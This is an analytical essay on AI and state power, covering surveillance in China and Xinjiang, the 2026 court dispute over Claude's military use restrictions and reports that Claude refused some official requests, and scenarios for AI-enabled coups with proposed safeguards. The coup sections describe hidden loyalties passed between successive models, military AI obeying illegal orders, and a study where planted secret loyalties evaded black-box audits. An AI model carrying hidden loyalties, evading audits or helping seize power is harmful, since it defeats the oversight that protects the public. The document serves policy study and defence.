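Better software would reduce false alarms, but people also learn to avoid whatever it looks for. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that Iran's cameras did not stop women from defying the headscarf law. The Iranian government put down the uprising of January 2026 with live ammunition.

These cases show that surveillance does not make a regime safe. They are weaker evidence against the Chinese findings, because nobody can list the protests that fear of identification prevented. A tool that stops a quarter of small local protests could still fail against a national movement.

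### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. China treats them as its citizens, so police surveillance there counts as internal coercion, although people who regard the region as a colony would call it imperial policing.

The evidence for mass detention is stronger than the evidence for what facial recognition contributed to it. The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) interviewed former detainees, examined official documents and concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention took place in "vocational" centres at least from 2017 to 2019. It could not confirm the total, but cited research estimating that 10 to 20 per cent of minority adults in some counties were in some form of detention in 2017–18.

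The office was more cautious about surveillance, using the words "alleged" and "reportedly". *UN Investigation Finds Human Rights Violations*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the office's description of iris scans, face images and a network of cameras with facial recognition. China rejected the whole assessment. WorldECR (2022), a journal on trade controls, quotes China's complaint that the report "distorts China's laws and policies".

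In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that connected Xinjiang police to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combined personal data and flagged people for investigation. The app showed the tasks officers received, but not how many people they detained. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published later that year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to detention centres. China called the leaked papers fabrications. If the bulletin is genuine, it ties automated alerts directly to detention, but it does not show how many alerts came from facial recognition rather than phones, travel records or informants.

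*AI-tocracy* adds little about Xinjiang. Its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of the region's public security contracts for facial recognition.

### Language models in censorship and monitoring

Large language models can read and sort text, so they could help censors find criticism that avoids forbidden words. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese data set with 133,000 examples of sensitive content, apparently meant for training a language model to recognise more of it. A month earlier, OpenAI had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor posts about protests in Western countries. The users claimed that the tool sent reports to Chinese authorities. Neither case shows how well the tools worked or how widely the state used them.

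Censorship can also make the models worse. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, explains that when people stop expressing dissent, developers have fewer examples to train a model on. Developers could use posts from X or Facebook, but people inside China often discuss politics in a different style. The shortage of examples may matter less for general-purpose models, which can follow a written description of what to look for.

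With a model that can read millions of messages, China's government would need fewer human censors, and governments elsewhere could use the same ability. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance.

### Exports to other governments

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215. China's exports went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, while American exports did not.

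Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point increase in the chance of a Chinese deal that year. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. This is some of the most direct evidence that fear of domestic opponents leads governments to buy a technology. That motive could not be tested for with the data on arms adoption.

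The measure of unrest is flawed because it includes coercion and investigations as well as protests, so a government's own crackdown could raise the count in the same year that it bought equipment. Beraja and colleagues also found that elections became less fair in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest, but they think both the purchases and the decline may result from a ruler's decision to tighten control. Of the 21 countries that bought the most during unrest, only one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. These numbers are too small to show that the technology kept anyone in power.

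### Police use in democracies

Police in democracies use similar tools. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, including the Xinjiang platform, British police vans with live facial recognition and American number-plate readers. In both democracies and autocracies, they found gaps in the law and users who ignored the rules meant to keep a human in charge. They chose systems with enough public information in English, so their work cannot show how common these failures are.

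The British vans compare passing faces with a list of wanted people, which is much easier than predicting dissent. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025, though this is the force's own count.

Independent courts can restrain the police in ways that Chinese courts do not:

- In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The force changed its policy and later resumed.
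- In Detroit, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match. Under a settlement reached in 2024, they may no longer arrest anyone on the strength of a match alone.
- In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Nikolay Glukhin, whom Moscow police had traced through cameras in the metro after he protested alone. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the ruling as a precedent for the court's member states. Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction.

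The European Union also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. Britain had no law specifically on the subject when its government began a consultation in December 2025, five years after the South Wales judgment. Courts usually act only after someone has discovered the surveillance and brought a case, by which time the police have built the system.

### The five facts for facial recognition

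- **First use:** October 1998 at the latest, in Newham, leaving aside tests and commercial uses.
- **First internal use:** the same. Chinese public security agencies were buying the software by 2013.
- **Gap:** zero.
- **Control:** police forces and local governments, with private firms supplying the software.
- **People needed:** a few desk officers to check matches, but many more to act on them. Xinjiang also needed guards and officials for its detention centres.

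## The dispute over Claude's use by the United States military

Thousands of Chinese firms make facial recognition software, so one firm's refusal to sell it to the police would hardly have mattered. Far fewer companies make the most capable general AI models. In 2026 one of them, Anthropic, refused to let the American military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government stopped doing business with the company, and Anthropic sued. The dispute tests whether a supplier can keep a government from using a powerful technology against its own citizens.

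### From contract to ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, and the facts it sets out are mostly undisputed. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Department staff used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser rules than the commercial one. The terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

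In autumn 2025 the department wanted Claude for a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

That month American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, Anthropic gave the court press reports that a later quarrel arose from the military's use of Claude in this operation. If the reports are right, this was external use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role when talking to another software supplier.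 Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

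The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him they were "very close".

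### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argues that an elected government, not a vendor, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. An "all lawful uses" clause leaves Congress and the courts to set the limits. If each vendor adds its own limits, unelected executives decide which lawful orders soldiers can carry out with the vendor's software. Those limits could differ between vendors and change with a new chief executive.

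Commanders also need to know in advance that a tool will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would be little help to an officer with only minutes to stop an attack. Lin found no other evidence that the company wanted a say in operations.

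Claude had also refused some official requests. PJ Media, another conservative site, reports that these involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on.

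### Anthropic's case

A promise to use Claude only in lawful ways protects people no better than the law does. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a hypothetical agency might lawfully hold the travel records, purchases and public posts of a million people, but have enough analysts to study only a thousand of them a year. The shortage of analysts protects the other 999,000. A model that could read everything would remove that protection without any change in the law.

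Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it thought Claude could not yet make lethal decisions reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in military operations. A developer usually knows its model's weaknesses better than a buyer does. The reliability argument will weaken if models become more reliable, unlike the argument about surveillance, which will grow stronger as they improve.

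Amodei also acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He offered several times to help it move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was only declining to sell two services, as companies routinely do.

The two sides' principles are easier to reconcile than their actions. A government can be entitled to choose a supplier that accepts its terms without being entitled to punish one that refuses them. Most of the litigation was about whether Hegseth had punished a supplier or only chosen a different one.

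### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that one law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers only the defence department, and that the challenge to its use went to Lin in California. The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to purchasing across the federal government. Challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

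| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Lin, 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| **Who must pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| **Free speech** | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
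| **Due process** | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |

Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and not against open disagreement over a contract. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. The government offered no evidence against this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly train restrictions into a future model.

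Lin thought the government's conduct showed that it did not fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude days before he called the company a danger, and Michael was still negotiating the day after the designation. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Michael had also written that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin took as direct evidence of retaliation.

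The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin also ruled against eight other agencies that had stopped using the company's products, but she left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies. Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that she did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech. He was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court.

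According to the opening of the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the court, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Press accounts disagree about who wrote the ruling. PJ Media quotes a Bloomberg Law report that credits Henderson with the majority opinion, and then describes her as the dissenter.

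The majority's reasoning depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that § 4713 does not require a bad motive. Katsas had no reason to doubt that the company acted with "noble intentions". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

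Henderson thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk legally becoming a national security threat. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

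Both readings have awkward consequences. AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the secretary could find a supply-chain risk in almost any model and choose which companies to exclude. But a weapon system that stops at the wrong moment can get soldiers killed, whatever its maker intended. The department could deal with that danger by buying a different product, as it can with any unsuitable equipment. It objected that doing so would not keep out Anthropic products supplied by other contractors. Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules already seem to cover subcontractors.

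The courts also described Claude's restrictions differently. Lin called the limits in the defence contract purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The majority stressed that Anthropic could enforce them through training. Both can be accurate, because a company that cannot change a model already in use can still train the next one to refuse.

The risk from such a change depends on whether the department would notice it before relying on the new model. Lin observed that the department tests each model on the kinds of task it has in mind, and that it had offered no evidence that those tests would miss a hidden restriction. The D.C. Circuit majority treated balancing such risks as the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's approach requires more evidence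 from the government, which makes abuse harder but could delay the government's response to a real threat.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

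On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government believes the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. That view is hard to reconcile with the number of companies that sell AI to the government.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for this prediction.

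Congress could settle by statute how much surveillance of Americans the law should allow, a question neither court was deciding. A statute would bind the government whichever company it bought from. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, but requiring them to report incidents would not limit surveillance.

### Supplier refusal as a check

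If a model does work that once took thousands of analysts, fewer employees can object, and the company that makes the model may be one of the few outsiders who can.

Anthropic was replaceable, like the American railway strikers of 1877, so its refusal did not leave the Pentagon without AI. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other vendors had never raised such concerns. In June, Michael said the department was about two-thirds of the way through its move to other suppliers. According to MeriTalk, these included OpenAI and Google, whose models the department was installing on classified networks.

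OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked memorandum to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". He runs a competing company and wrote the memorandum during a bitter dispute, so his description is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work. If they do work, the Pentagon still faces some limits from a supplier, but if Amodei is right, it has replaced a company that refused its demands with a more compliant one.

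Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures that followed its refusal could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Trade associations told Lin that other government contractors feared the same treatment. Since the September ruling, a company that insists on a restriction risks losing both its own contract and its work for other defence contractors. Few companies will take that risk often, and a smaller company might not survive losing that much business.

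Even so, the refusal brought the demand for unrestricted use into public view and led a court to examine the government's reasons. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If enough engineers at every leading company objected, the Pentagon would have more trouble finding a company willing to replace Anthropic.

Stronger suppliers would be a more effective check but also a new danger. A company that no government could replace might extract money or favours, or decide which wars a country could fight. Its executives would then hold something like the power of the Byzantine admirals who commanded the central fleet.

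### Permission and use

The dispute is about which uses of Claude are permitted, and it does not establish that anyone used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The demand for "all lawful uses" does not prove that the Pentagon was planning such surveillance, since officials may have wanted one rule for every supplier. But the contract is also poor evidence that the surveillance never happened, because Anthropic could not see how the department was using its models.

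The five facts for Claude's use by the military, leaving civilian uses aside, are therefore incomplete:

- **First use:** 2024, by American defence and intelligence agencies. The first reported use in a named operation was in January 2026, in the capture of Maduro.
- **First internal use:** none established.
- **Gap:** open after about two years.
- **Control:** Anthropic trained the models and set the terms of use, while the department tested them and decided when to put them into service.
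- **People needed:** unknown. A model could replace many of the analysts needed to watch a population, but officers would still have to act on what it found.

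## Whether advanced AI would let a few people seize power, and which rules would prevent it

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would seize power illegally, using AI in place of human supporters. A ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd cannot quickly find another army, but advanced AI might let him act without one. His problem is harder than that of a government whose AI supplier refuses a request, since the government can look for another supplier. There is no known case of an AI-enabled coup, so the evidence consists of arguments about future systems, tests on small existing ones and the history of other technologies.

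### From loyal AI to a coup

The most detailed account of the danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They focus on AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. In April 2025 they thought such AI was far beyond existing systems, but noted that many researchers considered it plausible within ten years. They estimate that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions of copies, each working day and night.

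With such systems, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. He could do much of this openly, since a commander-in-chief has a lawful reason to want military AI to follow his orders. A war scare would also leave little time for safeguards. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train robot soldiers to obey both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority. The robots then follow some illegal orders, including ones that could help him stage a coup.

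The head of an AI company could seize power less visibly. Suppose AI systems have replaced most of the company's human engineers and follow his instructions. He tells them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next model. That model builds the same loyalty into its successor, and eventually the armed forces buy weapons designed by a later model in the line. Military testers find nothing wrong because the AI behaves well until he gives the order.

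A few people could also gain capabilities that nobody else has. High costs already limit the number of leading companies, and one that automates its own research might pull far ahead of the rest. Safety rules can narrow access further. If a model is too dangerous for the public and for most employees, only senior executives or officials may have access, perhaps without anyone monitoring them. Exclusive access would make the other dangers worse, because an executive with the best AI could use it to hide an AI system's loyalty to them from outside auditors.

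Forethought describes several routes from here to a seizure of power:

| Route | What happens | Must the armed forces already use autonomous AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military AI obeys a leader's order to seize power | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | Military AI obeys someone outside the chain of command | Yes |
| Hacking | A group with the best cyber tools disables or takes over military AI | Yes |
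| Secret arms programme | AI and robots design and build a private force | No |
| Conventional coup or gradual takeover | AI helps with strategy, propaganda, surveillance or deceiving officers | No |

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson points out that established democracies rarely have military coups, but that elected leaders have dismantled the checks on their own power, as in Venezuela. AI could help such a leader even without armed robots. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI investigators, a president could examine every opponent's taxes while leaving supporters alone.

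### The need for people who can refuse

The argument depends heavily on the premise that rulers have always needed people who could refuse, and that with enough AI they would no longer need them. History supports the first part of that premise. The Soviet coup plotters of 1991 lost when their soldiers refused orders, and the Bolsheviks needed a large army to put down the rebellion in Tambov even though they had poison gas. Hired airmen in Spain and drones in Haiti reduced the need for willing soldiers but did not remove it.

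A plotter may not have to replace everyone. *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and important buildings to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. Davidson infers from this that a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of only a tenth of the military's AI systems, if the other nine-tenths did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

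Inaction is a poor safeguard, because an AI system that does nothing whenever the law is unclear helps whoever acts first, even if it looks neutral. But if it intervenes, it has to decide which side is legitimate, and few people would want to leave that decision to software.

A ruler who replaced his generals with AI would still face the guardianship dilemma, because he would have to trust the people who train and maintain it not to turn it against him. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the pay needed to keep a soldier loyal rises as the army shrinks. By the same logic, a ruler who depended on only a few engineers might have to pay each of them a great deal. He would escape the dilemma only if AI could also do the engineers' work and he could check the result.

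### Losing the same check without a plot

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose the power to refuse without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. If AI did the work instead, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and strikes would no longer put pressure on them.

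This account doesn't require anyone to have bad motives. A company that keeps human supervisors loses business to one that lets AI decide. Parents and employers spend less on training for jobs that AI will soon do, which makes people even less competitive with AI. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

American workers have received about 60 per cent of national output for more than a century, despite repeated waves of automation, which seems to count against the argument. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with them at nearly all mental work. Oil states are another comparison, because governments with large resource revenues are often less accountable. Norway has remained democratic, but it already had strong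 institutions when it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that voters would let this happen. While they still have the vote, they could tax AI profits, share out the money and keep humans in important posts. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Redistribution would therefore meet resistance, but it could still succeed.

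Unlike a coup, which puts a few people in power, gradual disempowerment might leave no person in power, because AI systems would make most decisions too quickly for anyone to oversee. Rules against plotters would do little to stop this, since it can happen without anyone breaking them, and Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Gradual disempowerment can also make a coup easier, because people whose work nobody needs would find it hard to resist one. Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that gradual changes deserve attention as well as deliberate grabs for power.

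### Objections to the coup argument

AI systems that replace human staff might still refuse to help someone seize power. OpenAI and Anthropic already instruct their models to avoid illegal acts. If a model reliably refused to help a plotter, every copy would refuse, whereas a general needs only some of his soldiers to obey. But a leader could order engineers to remove the refusals, and Forethought notes that some employees of AI companies already use models with few safeguards. Suppliers may also hesitate to build in refusals after the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Claude.

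A plotter might also face rivals with AI of their own. Davidson thinks even one other company with comparable systems would remove much of the danger, because each could inspect the other's models. This protection lasts only while the companies have similarly capable systems. If automated research let one of them make years of progress in a few months, its rivals might not be able to tell what it had built.

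The need for physical force is harder to overcome. Robots need factories, power and spare parts, and even Predator drones needed large crews on the ground. Davidson expects armed forces to use hundreds of specialised AI systems rather than one model, and told AXRP that it might be very hard for a company to keep hidden control of them all. In response to doubts about scale, Forethought argues that past coups have needed only a few battalions. That argument applies better to seizing a capital than to governing a country afterwards, when someone has to run the power stations and collect the taxes. A lasting takeover without public cooperation would therefore require much more automation than the coup itself.

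Fear of a coup can also help someone seize power. The plotters of Brumaire moved the French legislature out of Paris by claiming that a Jacobin conspiracy threatened it. A modern government could cite the danger of a corporate coup to take over the AI companies and gain exclusive access to their systems. Forethought opposes merging AI development into one national project unless necessary to reduce other risks. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed project could still be safer than the weak controls of 2025, but he would prefer several regulated companies.

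A safeguard is of limited use if a leader can remove it. Forethought gives two main reasons for hope. The first is that some rules can't be changed without other people's consent, such as the terms of service in a government's contract with an AI company. The second is that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic weakens the point about contracts, because a government can replace a supplier that refuses to change its terms. The point about opportunists is stronger, because a safeguard can deter them just by making a coup slower or harder to hide.

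Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He imagined two necessary steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which would give 16 per cent, and then wondered whether to add the risk from presidents to the risk from companies. The estimate shows how seriously he takes the danger but doesn't measure it.

### Six rules against a seizure of power

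The following rules are the main proposals for preventing such a coup. Each has a weak point, and most have a rough precedent.

| Rule | What it blocks | Who could defeat it | Nearest historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI follows the law over its commander | A leader's use of government AI for an illegal takeover | A leader who changes the law, or engineers who remove the training | Officers' duty to refuse illegal orders |
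| Audits for secret loyalties | Hidden control by a developer or spy | A developer with better AI than the auditors | Rulers' vetting of their guards |
| Access shared among branches of government | One branch outwitting the others | A party that controls every branch | The three Soviet nuclear briefcases |
| Several independent suppliers | One company's control of all military AI | Suppliers that build on the same model | Rival forces that guard against a coup |
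| Logged government use | Secret misuse by officials | Anyone who can edit or hide the logs | French clerks' copies of telegrams |
| Approval by more than one person | A leader or officer acting alone | A leader who appoints the other approvers | The two-person rule for nuclear weapons |

### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents serve their users loyally but refuse to break important laws for them. They use "agents" to mean systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which avoid crimes only when committing them would harm their employer. In one scenario, a president in a close election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent, and they disguise the attack as the work of foreign hackers. Human soldiers would have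 a legal duty to refuse that order and could go to prison if they obeyed.

The threat of lawsuits may be enough to restrain private users of AI, but governments are immune from many of them. Human officials still worry about prison, disgrace and hostile questions from a committee, none of which deters an AI agent by default. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that few participants disputed that legal liability would deter government AI less than it deters officials.

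O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress pay for government AI agents only if tests first show that the agents follow a core set of laws. They are most concerned about agents that carry out surveillance, prosecutions or policing. It is unclear whether the courts would see this condition as intruding on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

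An AI would have to know the law well to follow it. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82 per cent of the time but recalled the rules correctly only 59 per cent of the time. Newer models do better, but good test scores do not show that a model would refuse a president's illegal order if the president's own AI had written a clever justification for it.

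In a constitutional crisis, someone also has to decide what the law requires. If every AI system obeyed the supreme court without question, the judges could stage a coup themselves. Davidson suggests AI could predict what the judges would decide if they were acting reasonably and in good faith. This is sensible in easy cases, but in a crisis each side would accuse the other's judges of bad faith.

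Making AI obey every law also carries risks. The American colonies broke British law when they declared independence, and Davidson accepts that AI could lock in bad laws by making such lawbreaking impossible. He points out that an automated army would respond in some way if California illegally seceded, whether or not anyone had deliberately chosen that response. A short list of forbidden acts, such as using force to close a legislature or cancel an election, would be less likely to lock in bad laws than a duty to obey every law, but it would leave more loopholes.

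Law-following AI works best against a sudden coup. A leader who first wins control of the legislature can change the law, and the AI would then help him. A requirement to follow the law therefore does little against a gradual takeover unless there are some constitutional limits he cannot change.

Forethought tentatively suggests a stricter rule, under which fully autonomous weapons would never fire on the country's own citizens and human soldiers would have to deal with any insurrection. Soldiers can refuse orders, and the rule would keep them in the role where refusal matters most. The Chemical Weapons Convention does the reverse, banning tear gas in war but letting police use it at home. A leader could evade Forethought's rule by calling his opponents foreign agents, much as governments in civil wars have disputed who belongs to the community.

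### Audits, shared access and several suppliers

An audit for secret loyalties checks that a model is not loyal to any one person, unlike the vetting of palace guards, which checks that they are loyal to the ruler. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty in small models and found that questioning the models from outside mostly missed it, while checking the training data revealed it.

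This supports Forethought's view that auditors need access to a model's training data, its internal workings and the code that produced it. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse. The result may not carry over to advanced models, which could hide a loyalty better, although auditors would have better tools too. Davidson suggests depositing a copy of each model somewhere secure so that later auditors could test it with methods that do not yet exist, and a plotter would have to worry about discovery for years. A digital fingerprint would confirm that the copy matched the model in use.

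Sharing access means giving legislators, courts and auditors AI as capable as the president's. A committee could then examine a large set of emergency orders overnight instead of relying on the president's summary. Hadshar favours giving several branches of government the best systems. This safeguard can fail if someone with access joins the plot, as the Soviet defence minister did while holding one of the briefcases. Access also has to include computing power, because a legislature with the same model but a thousandth of the president's computers would still be at a serious disadvantage.

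Davidson imagines a robot that one company's AI controls and another company's AI can shut down. Using several suppliers in this way protects against hidden loyalties only to the extent that the suppliers are independent. Suppose that two suppliers each have a 10 per cent chance of selling AI with a hidden loyalty. If those chances are independent, the chance that both systems are compromised is 1 per cent. But if both companies used the same model to design their products, one hidden loyalty could spread to both, and the chance would be close to 10 per cent.

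Having more suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses an order. It is therefore a better safeguard against a disloyal company than against abuse of citizens by the government.

### Logs and joint approval

French telegraph clerks kept signed copies of private messages, which the state could use to monitor its citizens. Logs of government AI use would let legislators and judges monitor the state in a similar way. The logs would be most useful for detecting slow preparations for a coup, because requests that look innocent individually may look suspicious together. For example, someone who asks an AI to find flaws in military software may want to repair them or use them in an attack. Copies of the logs need to go to someone outside the agency that made the requests, because officials who can delete or classify the only copy have little reason to fear being caught.

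Logs would be read too late to stop a coup that takes a single night. Forethought proposes that several senior officials, and perhaps a court, approve major orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. Alternatively, many junior officers could each command a small group. This second arrangement is harder to defeat by appointing a few friends, because a general would still need many people to obey. But it would give up some of the savings that make automation attractive.

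Both arrangements could slow an army's response to an attack. The delay would do less harm if the extra approval applied only to use inside the country, where there is usually more time to consult. Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgment, a simpler safeguard than the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Whoever holds the switch could disable loyal forces as well as rebellious ones, so the switch would need joint control too.

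### Central control or wide access

Keeping a powerful AI system in a few hands makes it harder for terrorists, criminals and foreign spies to misuse it, but easier for the people who control it to overpower everyone else. Byzantine emperors who kept the making of Greek fire in the capital were safer from provincial rebels but no safer from their own admirals.

Forethought looks for a middle course that differs with the capability:

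- Military research would stay secret from the public, but several government bodies would oversee it.
- The people who protect important computer systems would get cyber tools before anyone else.
- Many employees and auditors would have access to AI that builds other AI.
- The public would normally get AI for planning and strategy, because it has many peaceful uses and is most dangerous when only one side has it.

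Anthropic took a similar approach to cyber tools in 2026. Its Claude Mythos model can find and exploit software flaws on its own, so the company limited access to selected partners to let them repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools. This was a sensible precaution against outsiders, but it left a private company to decide who deserved protection, with no law governing the choice.

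Even limited sharing adds risk, because each additional institution with access is another place from which a model could leak. For dangerous capabilities, the safest number of holders is therefore probably small but greater than one, provided that no single person can dismiss them all. Public access alone does not guarantee a check on central power. The French state, for example, controlled the telegraph that the public used.

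### Whether existing law covers use at home

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates some domestic uses of AI but excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exclusion depends on a system's purpose rather than its target, the Act does not cover an intelligence agency that monitors European citizens for national security, though national constitutions and human rights law may still limit the agency. If a police force later uses the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies.

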